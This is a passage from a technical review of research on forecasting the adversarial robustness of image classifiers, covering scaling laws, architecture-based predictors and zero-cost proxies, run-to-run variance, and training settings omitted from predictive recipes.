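With perfect images and unlimited size and data, only E remains, a loss of 0.48, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues take this as the limit of current methods. They estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. They conclude that progress will have to come from better training algorithms and architectures.

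The exact position of the ceiling is uncertain. No generator had an FID of 0, and the line that converts loss to accuracy comes from networks whose losses were far above 0.48 (the lowest was about 0.73 according to the formula). Approach 3 has a loss floor of 0.52, which converts to 87% accuracy on the same line, and Approach 1 has no floor. With PFGM++ images and 10²⁵ operations, several thousand times the compute of the best run, Approach 1 predicts a loss of 0.50, while Approaches 2 and 3 predict 0.61 and 0.63. These losses convert to accuracies of 88% for Approach 1 and about 80% for the other two, though Bartoldson and colleagues call the results similar.

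They looked for independent support by studying attacked images that no longer fit their labels. The three team members and GPT-4 labeled all 2,629 images that had fooled the best network and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The people then labeled the original versions. Their accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked versions, and at least 21% lower for each person.

The team then assumed that people would label the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, since the network had done so. This puts average human accuracy at 90.46% over the whole test set, very close to the formula's ceiling. GPT-4's accuracy is 85.31% under the same assumption.

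An image counted as valid if at least two of the four judges labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid, and in 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A picture of a horse, for example, could come to look like a dog. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

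The study is better evidence that a ceiling exists below 100% than that the ceiling is 90%. The attack targeted the network, not the people, so 90.46% doesn't measure how well people would do against an attack designed for them. The images were also difficult, and the three people mislabeled more than a tenth of them even in their original form. The close match between the human figure and the formula's floor may be partly luck. Another network would fail on different images, and the attack would alter them differently, so the human figure could change while the floor stayed the same.

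### The record in 2026

The highest RobustBench score for this threat model is now 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's robust networks with ordinary classifiers. The top network, MeanSparse, is a modified WideResNet-94-16. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same architecture to reach 73.71%, so the latest gain of 1.57 points did not come from a larger network. *VanillaBench* covers 98 networks for this threat model, none from after 2024. MeanSparse labels 93.6% of clean images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network in first place, apparently from an older version of the ranking.

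### How much depends on the fitting

Decisions that look minor can greatly change the constants of a scaling law. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, most of them about language models. Forty-five gave a quantified law, but only 28 described how they fitted the curve and 19 provided their analysis code. Most reported no meaningful validation.

Li and colleagues then fitted scaling laws to three collections of language models, changing one decision at a time. Their baseline was the form that Approach 2 extends. Every decision they examined affected the result:

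- Leaving out all models above about 100 million parameters caused a major shift in the predicted best ratio of data to model size.
- Using one learning rate for all sizes, instead of tuning it for each, changed the fitted law dramatically.
- The optimizer's starting values mattered too. On their own models, a search from 4,500 starting points often gave the law that differed most from the published one, which suggests that the fitting problem has many local optima.

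By these standards the work of Bartoldson and colleagues is careful. They tuned the learning rate for each dataset size, tried three methods, and published the starting values, the rule for dropping runs, and the constants they got without that rule. But they give no range for any constant, and several of their conclusions depend on small differences. For instance, whether to grow the network faster than the dataset depends on whether the size exponent is 0.56 (Approach 1) or 0.48 (Approach 2).

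### Why robustness needs so much data

A theoretical result in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) helps explain why the number of images matters so much. The paper constructs a classification problem that is easy to solve but almost impossible to solve robustly without a huge training set. Each example is a list of numbers. All but the last are +1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last number is tiny, and its sign also reveals the label.

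An ordinary classifier needs only the last number. An attacker can set that number to zero with a very small change, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary rule, which requires training on every combination of the other numbers. Prach and Lampert make the list long enough that the training set contains at most one in 64 combinations. The classifier can do no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

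They found a milder version of this in CIFAR-10. Removing the 512 directions in which the images vary most left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on what remained reached about 85% accuracy. A robust network can't rely on signals this faint, because a small perturbation can erase them.

Prach and Lampert also measured the effect of data directly by training networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for the smaller subsets to keep compute constant. Doubling the data added about five percentage points of certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a mathematical guarantee rules out any successful attack. More compute without more data helped much less. Across three datasets, accuracy rose with data in an S-shaped curve, with slow gains at first, then a steady gain per doubling, then a plateau.

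These numbers don't transfer to the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues because the networks have a special design that makes the guarantee possible, and because the perturbation limit applies to the overall (Euclidean) size of the change, not to each pixel value. Still, in both studies, additional images helped more than additional passes over the same ones.

### Size and data in other kinds of robustness

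Outside adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the relative importance of model size and data can look quite different. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 published vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. The attacks included color changes, geometric masks laid over the image, corruptions such as those in the ImageNet-C benchmark, and changes of artistic style. They did not use the models' gradients or keep to a perturbation limit.

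When each input was considered alone, ten times as much training data was associated with a drop of 3.16 percentage points in the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images that the attack turns into errors. Ten times as many parameters was associated with a drop of 13.39 points. But the larger models had usually been trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59). When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both inputs together, the effect of data fell to 0.46 points, while the effect of size fell only to 12.53. Most of the apparent benefit of data had come from the larger models that used it. Bartoldson and colleagues avoided this problem by training every network on every dataset size.

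Neither version of the law includes data quality, though it clearly mattered. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million curated images and did slightly better than models trained on about 155 times as many images from the web.

Size alone doesn't reliably predict a language model's robustness. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters by adding text to their input. Without adversarial training, larger models were often more robust, but not always. In one case, on spam detection, a more than fiftyfold increase in size made the attack more successful. With adversarial training the pattern was clearer, and larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute overall, because a larger model uses more compute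 to process each example.

Robustness can also depend on how much compute a model uses when it answers. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that more of this compute can make vision-language models much more robust, but the benefit depends on how they were trained. A formula based only on model size and data size would not include this effect.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used data from Howe and colleagues to fit a formula for the compute that adversarial training needs to bring the attack success rate on spam detection below 10%. This compute grows as a power of model size, and the exponent stays between 0.55 and 0.66 whichever size is left out of the fit. Adversarially training a model ten times as large therefore takes about four times as much compute, while its original training took ten times as much. A fit without the largest model also predicted the compute for that model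 to within its margin of error. The formula holds for only one way of training. When training used a weaker attack that adds random text, no model reached the 10% target.

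## The case for predicting from the network's architecture

The regression on 320 recipes and the scaling formulas describe a network mainly by its number of parameters. Two networks with the same number of parameters can connect their layers very differently, which may affect their robustness. Researchers in neural architecture search (NAS), which automates the design of networks, therefore try to predict robustness from a description of the connections, or from quick measurements on a network whose weights are still random. If this works, a developer could compare thousands of designs before training any of them.

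### A search space of 6,466 networks

Most of the evidence comes from NAS-Bench-201, a set of small image classifiers that share an outer structure and differ only in their cell, a block that repeats throughout the network. Each cell has four nodes, which hold intermediate results, and six edges, which connect each node to every later one. Each edge applies one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, average pooling, a skip connection (which copies its input unchanged) or zero (which blocks it).

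This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, but many are equivalent. If every edge into a node is zero, for example, the operations on the edges out of it make no difference. Removing the duplicates leaves 6,466 distinct networks.

Two datasets record how robust these networks are. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper published the first in 2023. They took networks that had received only ordinary training and attacked them with PGD, the related single-step attack FGSM, and two of the attacks in AutoAttack, using perturbation limits from 0.1/255 to 8/255.

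Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS Under Adversarial Training*, built the second by training all 6,466 networks adversarially, with three random starts on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet16-120 (16×16-pixel images in 120 classes). The 58,194 runs took about 107,000 GPU hours, or less than two per run. Every run used seven attack steps and 50 epochs, so differences between networks come only from the architecture and chance.

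The architecture made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM ranged from about 40% to 70%, apparently at a limit of 3/255. However, much of this range comes from cells that few developers would choose. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, the best cell with no zero edges scored 48.3%, the best with two scored 47.1%, and the best with four scored 31.9%. The top ten cells were also similar, with 3×3 convolutions on most edges and a skip connection on one.

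### How well one ranking predicts another

Wu and colleagues compared the two datasets using Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The table gives the correlations on CIFAR-10, with both attacks at 8/255.

| After ordinary training | Correlation with clean accuracy after adversarial training | Correlation with PGD accuracy after adversarial training |
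|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.977 | 0.970 |
| FGSM accuracy | 0.898 | 0.937 |
| PGD accuracy | 0.313 | 0.382 |

An undefended network's accuracy on clean images is a far better guide than its accuracy under PGD attack, which is a poor one, to how robust its architecture will be after adversarial training. This is useful because ordinary training needs less compute. Counted in forward passes as before, an ordinary iteration takes three and a standard adversarial iteration with seven attack steps takes 17.

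Among the adversarially trained networks, clean and PGD accuracy have a correlation of 0.985. Wu and colleagues found that the two rankings agree less well among the best architectures, which are the ones a developer has to choose between. Even so, selecting for clean accuracy loses little PGD accuracy. The team ran a local search, which moves step by step to better neighboring cells, and let it look up 150 networks. The cells it found averaged 48.1% PGD accuracy when it selected for PGD accuracy and 47.8% when it selected for clean accuracy. The best cell in the dataset scored 48.2%.

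The correlation between rankings on the three image datasets is also reportedly high, so a developer could search on a small dataset and use the result on a larger one.

### Measuring a network before training

Measuring clean accuracy still requires training the network. A zero-cost proxy is a score computed on the untrained network, usually from one small batch of images and a single forward and backward pass. One such proxy, nwot, uses the fact that each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. Recording these outcomes as 1 and 0 gives each image a binary code. If two images have similar codes, such as 1011 and 1010, the untrained network processes them almost alike, and it may be hard to train it to tell them apart. The score is higher when the codes in the batch differ more.

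Another proxy, jacov, compares how the output responds to small changes in each image, and gives a higher score when the responses differ between images. A third, snip, estimates how much removing individual weights would change the loss. Simple counts, such as the number of parameters, also serve as proxies.

In *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies from Neural Architecture Performance Prediction to Model Robustness*, Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper (2023) tested whether 15 proxies can predict robust accuracy. Using the dataset of normally trained networks, they fitted a random forest to 80% of the networks (about 5,170) and tested it on the rest. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the rows.

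The table gives R² on the held-out networks, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. All attacks have a limit of 1/255. The "one proxy" columns give the scores of forests that use only the proxy with the highest feature importance.

| Target | CIFAR-10, all proxies | CIFAR-10, one proxy | ImageNet16-120, all proxies | ImageNet16-120, one proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
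| Clean accuracy | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| FGSM | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| PGD | 0.65 | −0.31 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| APGD (self-adjusting PGD) | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Square Attack | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Robust accuracy was harder to predict than clean accuracy on all three image datasets. Lukasik and colleagues conclude that one proxy is enough to predict clean accuracy, but that predicting robust accuracy takes several together. The CIFAR-10 results fit this conclusion well. The negative score for PGD means the forest did worse than guessing the average, probably because its trees fitted noise in a single uninformative input.

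The contrast is much weaker on ImageNet16-120, where jacov alone predicts accuracy under PGD almost as well as it predicts clean accuracy, and predicts accuracy under APGD slightly better. Whether many proxies are needed therefore depends on the dataset and the attack.

The importance scores don't consistently identify the same few proxies as the ones that matter for robustness. Lukasik and colleagues mainly used Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on an input reduce the squared error, and which they warn is hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. The five most important proxies were different for each attack on CIFAR-10, while the same four ranked highest for every attack on CIFAR-100. When they instead shuffled one proxy's values at a time and measured how much the predictions worsened, a proxy called zen gained importance, although it had the weakest correlation with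 accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The proxies also overlap. A forest that predicted clean and PGD accuracy together on CIFAR-10 had an R² of 0.81, and leaving out its most important proxy lowered this only to 0.79.

This study appeared in July 2023, five months before Debenedetti and colleagues described their own work as the first attempt to predict robustness without training. That description is too broad, because Lukasik and colleagues had already predicted the robust accuracy of held-out networks from measurements made before training. Debenedetti and colleagues can still claim to be the first to predict the results of adversarial training from choices such as the loss and the number of attack steps.

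A perturbation limit of 1/255 is an eighth of the usual 8/255. At the usual limit, the accuracy of undefended networks can fall close to zero, which leaves hardly any differences to predict. An R² of 0.65 at 1/255 is therefore weak evidence about how accurately the forecasts would predict robust accuracy as RobustBench measures it.

### Counting operations and paths

Much of the proxies' success may come simply from tracking how many convolutions a network has. In *Surprisingly Strong Performance Prediction with Neural Graph Features*, Kadlecová, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) found that the nwot scores of NAS-Bench-201 networks form clusters, one for each number of convolutions in the cell. Cells with more convolutions score higher, and on CIFAR-10 they also tend to be more accurate. Among networks with the same number of convolutions, many proxies rank poorly. The correlation between jacov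 and clean accuracy is 0.8 for cells with one convolution and 0 for cells with five.

They therefore proposed predicting directly from the cell's wiring. Their neural graph features count how often each operation occurs and how many edges of a given kind enter or leave a node. They also measure the shortest and longest paths from input to output that use only certain operations. For example, if a single skip connection links the input to the output, the shortest path over skip connections has length one. These features need no images and take well under a second per network to compute.

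To test them on robustness, Kadlecová and colleagues fitted random forests to 32, 128 or 1,024 of the normally trained networks. The table shows the average Kendall correlation over 50 repetitions for PGD at 1/255 on CIFAR-10. The Kendall correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the forest ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly.

| Inputs | 32 networks | 128 networks | 1,024 networks |
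|---|---|---|---|
| List of the operation on each edge | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Zero-cost proxies | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Graph features | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| All three | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

Using the graph features, a forest put about 84% of pairs in the right order (ignoring ties) when trained on 1,024 networks, and about 66% when trained on 32. The plain list of operations fully specifies the cell, so it contains all the information in the graph features, but the forest has to learn from examples which combinations of edges form a path. With the list, it needed 1,024 networks to do about as well as it did with the graph features and 128 networks. A good description of the architecture can therefore replace hundreds of training runs, which would save even more compute if each run used adversarial training.

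Predicting from the architecture beats using proxies only when there is enough data, and combining the two still helps. Kadlecová and colleagues suggest that accuracy may depend partly on how training proceeds, which can't be predicted from the wiring alone.

Accuracy under a weaker attack is sometimes harder to predict. With 1,024 networks, predictions from graph features had a correlation of 0.67 with actual accuracy at a limit of 1/255, but only 0.63 at 0.5/255. The correlation rose to 0.82 at 0.1/255, but that task is close to predicting clean accuracy, where the correlation was 0.83. A limit of 0.1/255 is a tenth of a brightness level, so saving the image in the usual format would remove the perturbation.

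Graph features also don't transfer easily. Search spaces with different operations need new features, and the most important inputs for predicting clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed between search spaces. For example, jacov ranked first on NAS-Bench-201 but was not in the top ten on two other search spaces. The four WideResNets in the grid of Debenedetti and colleagues all repeat the same kind of block, so block features would be identical for all four, and a predictor would need depth and width as separate inputs.

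### Proxies for adversarially trained networks

There is a theoretical reason to think that measurements on an untrained network could predict robustness after adversarial training. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a table with one number for every pair of training images:

$$k(x_i, x_j) = \left\langle \frac{\partial f(x_i)}{\partial \theta},\; \frac{\partial f(x_j)}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle$$

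The number is large if a weight update that changes the output for one image also strongly changes it for the other. Wu and colleagues proved that, for a sufficiently wide network, the error under attack has an upper bound whose main term is proportional (up to logarithmic factors) to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ell^2\, y^{\top} K^{-1} y}{n}}$$

Here ℓ is the number of layers, n the number of training examples, y the list of their labels and K the kernel matrix. If the kernel barely distinguishes some images, K has an eigenvalue near zero and the bound can become very large. With purely adversarial training, K comes from images attacked twice in a row, so it can differ from the kernel that governs clean accuracy.

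In their dataset, kernels computed on attacked images correlated better with the results of adversarial training than kernels computed on clean images. But the theory treats training as nearly linear in the weights, and they acknowledge that this approximation can't fully explain how practical networks succeed.

The proxies did less well as a search method. Three training-free methods, including nwot, found cells with a PGD accuracy of 47.1% to 47.2%, about the same as random search's average of 47.1%, and a fourth found one with only 37.9%. But random search could look up the results of 150 trained networks, so matching it without training any saves substantial computation. The match is also a sign that many cells come within about a point of the best.

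Newer proxies target robustness directly. *Zero-Cost Proxy for Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Feng, Ou and colleagues, 2025) multiplies two measurements of the untrained network and negates the product, so that a higher score predicts more robustness. One factor is the exponential of an average over the kernel. The other measures how quickly the loss gradient changes as an image moves in the direction of an attack. If the gradient changes slowly, the loss is less sharply curved and an attacker should gain less. Both factors use only clean images and small shifts of them, so the method doesn't need to run an attack.

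To test the proxy, Feng and colleagues scored 1,000 random architectures from a larger search space and adversarially trained the one with the highest score. Scoring took about 25 minutes on one GPU. The chosen architecture reached 49.97% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.59% for the best architecture from earlier searches for robustness. Those earlier searches had improved by only 0.07 percentage points on PDARTS, a method that searches only for clean accuracy and had found an architecture with 48.52%.

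Feng and colleagues also built Tiny-RobustBench, a dataset of adversarially trained architectures, because they considered the undefended networks uninformative under strong attacks. They report that their proxy correlates with robustness more strongly than any other they compared. However, one step in its derivation assumes that the clean kernel's smallest eigenvalue rises with clean accuracy and falls with robust accuracy, which conflicts with the results of Wu and colleagues. In a set of networks where those two accuracies have a rank correlation of 0.985, a measurement can correlate positively with one and negatively with the other only if both correlations are weaker than about 0.17. The proxy may still work, but this explanation for it can't hold in every search space.

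*TRNAS* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes another training-free score for robustness. It reports that scoring 1,000 architectures takes about half as long as with an earlier robustness proxy. A full search reportedly takes about 15 minutes on one GPU, so speed is no longer the obstacle for these methods.

The gains from architecture are small compared with those from data and scale. Feng and colleagues' architecture has 3.4 million parameters and scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the next-best architecture. The best WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues has about a hundred times as many parameters and scored 73.71%. RobustBench ranks this WideResNet ahead of MeanSparse because a further attack cut MeanSparse's accuracy to 73.10%.

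### A predictor for networks that share weights

*ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) reports the most accurate published forecasts from architecture. Its goal was to produce robust networks for many devices without training one for each. The method is to train a single large network that contains more than 10¹⁹ smaller ones. A developer extracts a smaller network by using fewer layers or fewer channels per layer, and the smaller network keeps its weights from the large one.

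Training starts with 300 epochs of TRADES on the full network. Three further stages of 120 epochs each train smaller networks to match the full network's outputs on clean and attacked images. The first of these stages varies only the width of the blocks, the second also varies the depth, and the third also varies the number of channels inside each block.

Mousavi and colleagues then measured the robust accuracy of 2,000 of the subnetworks with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They fitted a simple neural network to predict clean and robust accuracy from the depth, width and inner channels of each stage. On 300 other subnetworks, the root mean squared error was 0.72 percentage points for robust accuracy and 0.73 or 0.76 points for clean accuracy (the paper gives both figures).

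These networks were adversarially trained and attacked at the usual limit, so this result is closer to the forecasting problem than results on undefended networks are. But an error of 0.72 points is hard to judge without knowing how much the scores vary. If their standard deviation were one point, always guessing the average would give an error of one point. Sharing weights probably makes the scores more alike, and it removes one source of random variation, because the subnetworks don't each start from their own random weights.

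ProARD's predictor replaces the attack that would measure a subnetwork's robustness, not a training run. Once the large network is trained, its subnetworks are ready to use, and only testing them takes time. To forecast the effect of training with another loss or number of attack steps, a developer would have to train the large network again and measure a new sample of subnetworks.

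## The case that the recipe leaves too much out

The regression, the scaling formulas and the architecture scores forecast robustness from a short description of a training run. A skeptic can object that every such description is incomplete. If two runs match on every listed input but their robustness differs by several points, no predictor limited to those inputs can forecast both correctly. Debenedetti and colleagues found such a pair in the study that presented their predictor.

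### One recipe, two scores

Gowal and colleagues had published the WideResNet-70-16 recipe from the worked example above two years earlier and reported 63.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. With the same listed settings, Debenedetti and colleagues got 59.92%.

They had written the training code themselves, starting from timm, a public library of image models. They used the papers, the released code and advice from an earlier reimplementation. One tip was that computing the attack should not update the statistics of the batch normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through the network. They then rechecked the code, architectures and hyperparameters and still could not match the result. They suspect the best methods are brittle, meaning small changes in the training setup greatly reduce robustness.

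Both networks have the same six inputs, so the predictor must give them the same forecast. If its data included both scores, the forecast that minimizes squared error would be their average, 61.75%, which misses each by 1.83 points. More trees or more training runs would not reduce this error. The gap is also large compared with the effect of compute. Under the same study's compute-only law, going from 59.92% to 63.58% takes nearly 400 times as much compute, or about 50 times if the exponent is the largest that rounds to 0.01.

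A defender of the regression can answer that a predictor only needs to work within one codebase. All 320 networks were trained with the same code, so every score already includes the effect of its unlisted settings. This is a good answer for a laboratory that forecasts its own runs, but most of the possible savings depend on other people reusing the data with their own code. If a change of code shifts every recipe's score by the same amount, they can train two or three recipes, measure the shift and add it to the forecasts. If the shift depends on the recipe, even the predicted ranking may be wrong. One failed reproduction can't show whether the shift is the same for every recipe.

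### How much a rerun changes the score

Chance is another possible explanation. Two runs of the same code differ in their random starting weights, the order of the images and the random start of each attack. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five runs of standard adversarial training with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under 100-step PGD averaged 52.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.18 percentage points.

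Other studies found more variation between runs. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives AutoAttack results over three seeds for WideResNet-28-10 networks trained with a single attack step, a less stable method. The standard deviations ranged from 0.37 to 0.68 points at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and reached 0.89 at 10/255. For attacks that change only a few pixels, *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports variation of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. Hardly any of this variation comes from the test, since scores barely changed when Croce and colleagues repeated AutoAttack with four seeds on trained networks.

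This variation sets a floor under the error of any forecast. Suppose a recipe's score has mean m and standard deviation σ across seeds, and the forecast is p. The expected squared error on a new run is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\text{score} - p)^2\right] = (m - p)^2 + \sigma^2$$

Even a perfect predictor, with p = m, has a typical error of σ, which on this evidence is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.7 points. The lower figure is probably closer for ten-step training, though five runs give only a rough estimate of σ (95% interval 0.11 to 0.52).

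A floor this low still allows useful forecasts but makes close rankings unreliable. The best network in the grid beat the one just described by 0.22 points. If that were the true difference between the two recipes, rerunning both would reverse their order about one time in five with σ = 0.18, and two times in five with σ = 0.6. Debenedetti and colleagues trained each recipe once because repeats would have cost too much, and they list the lack of confidence intervals as a limitation.

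The reproduction almost certainly failed because of a systematic difference between the two codebases, since chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 3.66 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so the gap is 14 standard deviations if σ = 0.18 and more than four if σ = 0.6.

### Settings outside the six inputs

The recipe could leave out many settings that affect robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings used by 21 published methods on CIFAR-10. Batch sizes ranged from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, was 0.0002 in nine of the methods, 0.0005 in eight and 0.0001 in four.

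In their own experiments, a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. They also compared the settings in the original TRADES code with those in a well-known implementation of standard adversarial training. The two differ in weight decay, in how the attack sets its random starting point, and in how batch normalization works during the attack. Together these differences changed robust accuracy by about five points, more than the gap that Debenedetti and colleagues could not explain.

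The table gives some other effects that Pang and colleagues measured. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly uncertain labels, and warmup raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training.

| Change | Network and test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer: SGD with momentum to AdamW | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.51% to 42.39% |
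| Batch size: 128 to 512, same learning rate | WideResNet-34-10, ten-step PGD | 56.60% to 50.17% |
| Batch size: 128 to 512, learning rate four times as high | WideResNet-34-10, ten-step PGD | 56.60% to 55.49% |
| Label smoothing: none to 0.2 | WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack | 52.19% to 53.00% |
| Warmup: none to 15 epochs | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | 48.51% to 48.12% |

The last two changes are small enough that chance could account for much of them. The batch size results show that settings can depend on each other, since a higher learning rate recovers most of the loss. An omitted setting can also alter the effect of an included one. Several smooth activation functions, such as ELU and SELU, did much worse with a weight decay of 0.0005, so Pang and colleagues tested them at a tenth of that value. Researchers who used only 0.0005 would have attributed the poor results to the activation functions.

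The six inputs also omit data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), a small ResNet with standard adversarial training reached 44.86% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Blanking out random squares raised this to 49.95%, and adding a learned set of color and shape changes raised it to 55.18%. Much of the gain probably comes from preventing overfitting late in training. Pang and colleagues kept the best checkpoint of each run instead of the last, and their ResNet-18 reached 53.58% without these augmentations, though under a weaker attack. A predictor should therefore also include the choice of checkpoint as an input.

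All of these settings are fixed before training starts, so omitting them is a flaw in the six-input list, not in predicting from the recipe in general. But covering three values of weight decay, three batch sizes and two kinds of augmentation would multiply the grid by 18, to 5,760 networks and about 180,000 GPU hours. A regression doesn't require every combination, but it does require enough of them to estimate which settings interact.

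### How irregular the response can be

Covering a setting is harder still if robustness varies irregularly with it. In *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues varied the perturbation limit used in training and the share of each batch that the trainer replaces with attacked images. They trained each of the 50 configurations (five limits by ten shares) ten times on MNIST (handwritten digits) and ten times on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and averaged the results.

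On SVHN, robust accuracy had several peaks and valleys. A search found one peak of 40.0% at a share of 0.48 and a limit of 0.049 (with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1), and another of 38.3% at a share of 0.22 and a limit of 0.032. The second is arguably better, because clean accuracy there was 85.6%, compared with 70.9% at the first. The best settings for MNIST, a share of 0.86 and a limit of 0.49, were far from both. Duesterwald and colleagues conclude that no single setting works everywhere.

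A tree fitted to a coarse grid would miss any peak that lies between grid values. But some of the peaks may come from the plotting, since the surface is a cubic interpolation through only five limits. The networks were also small, and Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the steepest drops to limited capacity. They mention that others had trained a wider network on SVHN using only attacked images. The surface for large WideResNets could be much smoother.

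Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied four hyperparameters of ordinary training: the learning rate (from 0.0001 to 0.4), weight decay (0.000001 to 0.01), momentum (0.8 to 0.99) and batch size (32 to 2,048). They changed one at a time, kept the others at common defaults and averaged three runs per setting. Neither of their two attackers sees the target network's weights. The transfer attacker designs perturbations on ten other networks and then tries them on the target. The query attacker runs Square Attack with 500 queries to the target. Both attacks had a perturbation limit of 8/255 and were run on 1,000 test images. The table gives the results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

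| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 0% | 26% |

Lowering the learning rate helps against transfer attacks but hurts against query attacks. Zimmer and Karame's explanation is that a high learning rate tends to produce a smooth network, meaning one whose loss changes gradually around each image, so a query attack needs a larger perturbation. The networks an attacker uses to craft transfer attacks are typically smooth too, and perturbations transfer more easily between similar networks. Weight decay and batch size also had opposite effects on the two attacks. The largest gains came from groups of networks trained on separate parts of the data, up to 64 points against transfer attacks and 28 against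 query attacks.

These networks had no adversarial training, so the figures don't carry over to the AutoAttack scores of robust networks. The best tuned single network kept 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack, which was 18 and 38 points below an adversarially trained network. Even for robust networks, though, a predictor fitted to one attack may recommend the wrong learning rate for another.

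### Properties of the training data

The six inputs also leave out the quality of the synthetic images, which the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues includes.

Research on text classifiers suggests how much a fuller description of the training data could add. In *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data and Adversarial Robustness*, Dang, Le and Le (2024) drew many small training sets from nine public text collections and computed 13 features of each. These include the number of classes, the number of distinct words or word pieces, how far apart the classes lie in a numerical representation of the texts, and the error rate of a small classifier trained on the same data. They fine-tuned language models such as BERT and RoBERTa on each set and averaged the success rates of four attacks that alter words or characters.

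A random forest predicted this average from the 13 features with a mean absolute error of 3.7 percentage points for BERT and 2.5 for RoBERTa. On text collections it had not been trained on, the errors were 4.5 and 4.4 points. Higher robustness was associated with a larger vocabulary and fewer classes, though the predictions were poor beyond ten classes. When Dang and colleagues trained the forest on three models and tested it on a fourth, R² was between 0.62 and 0.81.

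This is evidence that a recipe is incomplete without a description of the data, and that one can be added, since all 13 features are available before fine-tuning. Unlike in adversarial training, the time saved comes mostly from skipping the attacks. In one example, the forecast took 153 seconds and the usual procedure took 4,808, of which 131 went to fine-tuning and the rest to the attacks. The data features would matter for a predictor that has to work across datasets, but they would add little for the grid of CIFAR-10 networks, because every network trained on the same real images and half also trained on the same synthetic ones.

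### Measurements on the trained network

If the recipe is incomplete, the finished network might supply what is missing. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, tested this on a larger set of networks than the grid of 320. They varied eight settings on CIFAR-10:

- the architecture (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-10 or WideResNet-34-10)
- the training method (ordinary training, standard adversarial training, TRADES, or MART, a loss that emphasizes misclassified images)
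- one or ten attack steps
- plain SGD, or a version that also perturbs the weights during training
- a batch size of 32, 64, 128 or 256
- data augmentation or none
- extra data or none
- early stopping or none

The eight settings would make 1,536 combinations, but ordinary training has no attack steps to vary, which leaves 1,344. The six-input regression omits four of the eight settings: the optimizer, batch size, augmentation and early stopping.

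Kim and colleagues mainly studied the robust generalization gap rather than robust accuracy itself. The gap is robust accuracy on the training images minus robust accuracy on the test images, both under ten-step PGD. It ranged from 0 to 70 points. Some networks withstood every attack on the training images, but none exceeded 65% robust accuracy on the test images. A network with a small gap can still be less robust than one with a large gap. For example, a network with 50% robust accuracy on training images and 48% on test images has a gap of 2 points, while one with 95% and 55% has a gap of 40 points but resists more attacks on new images.

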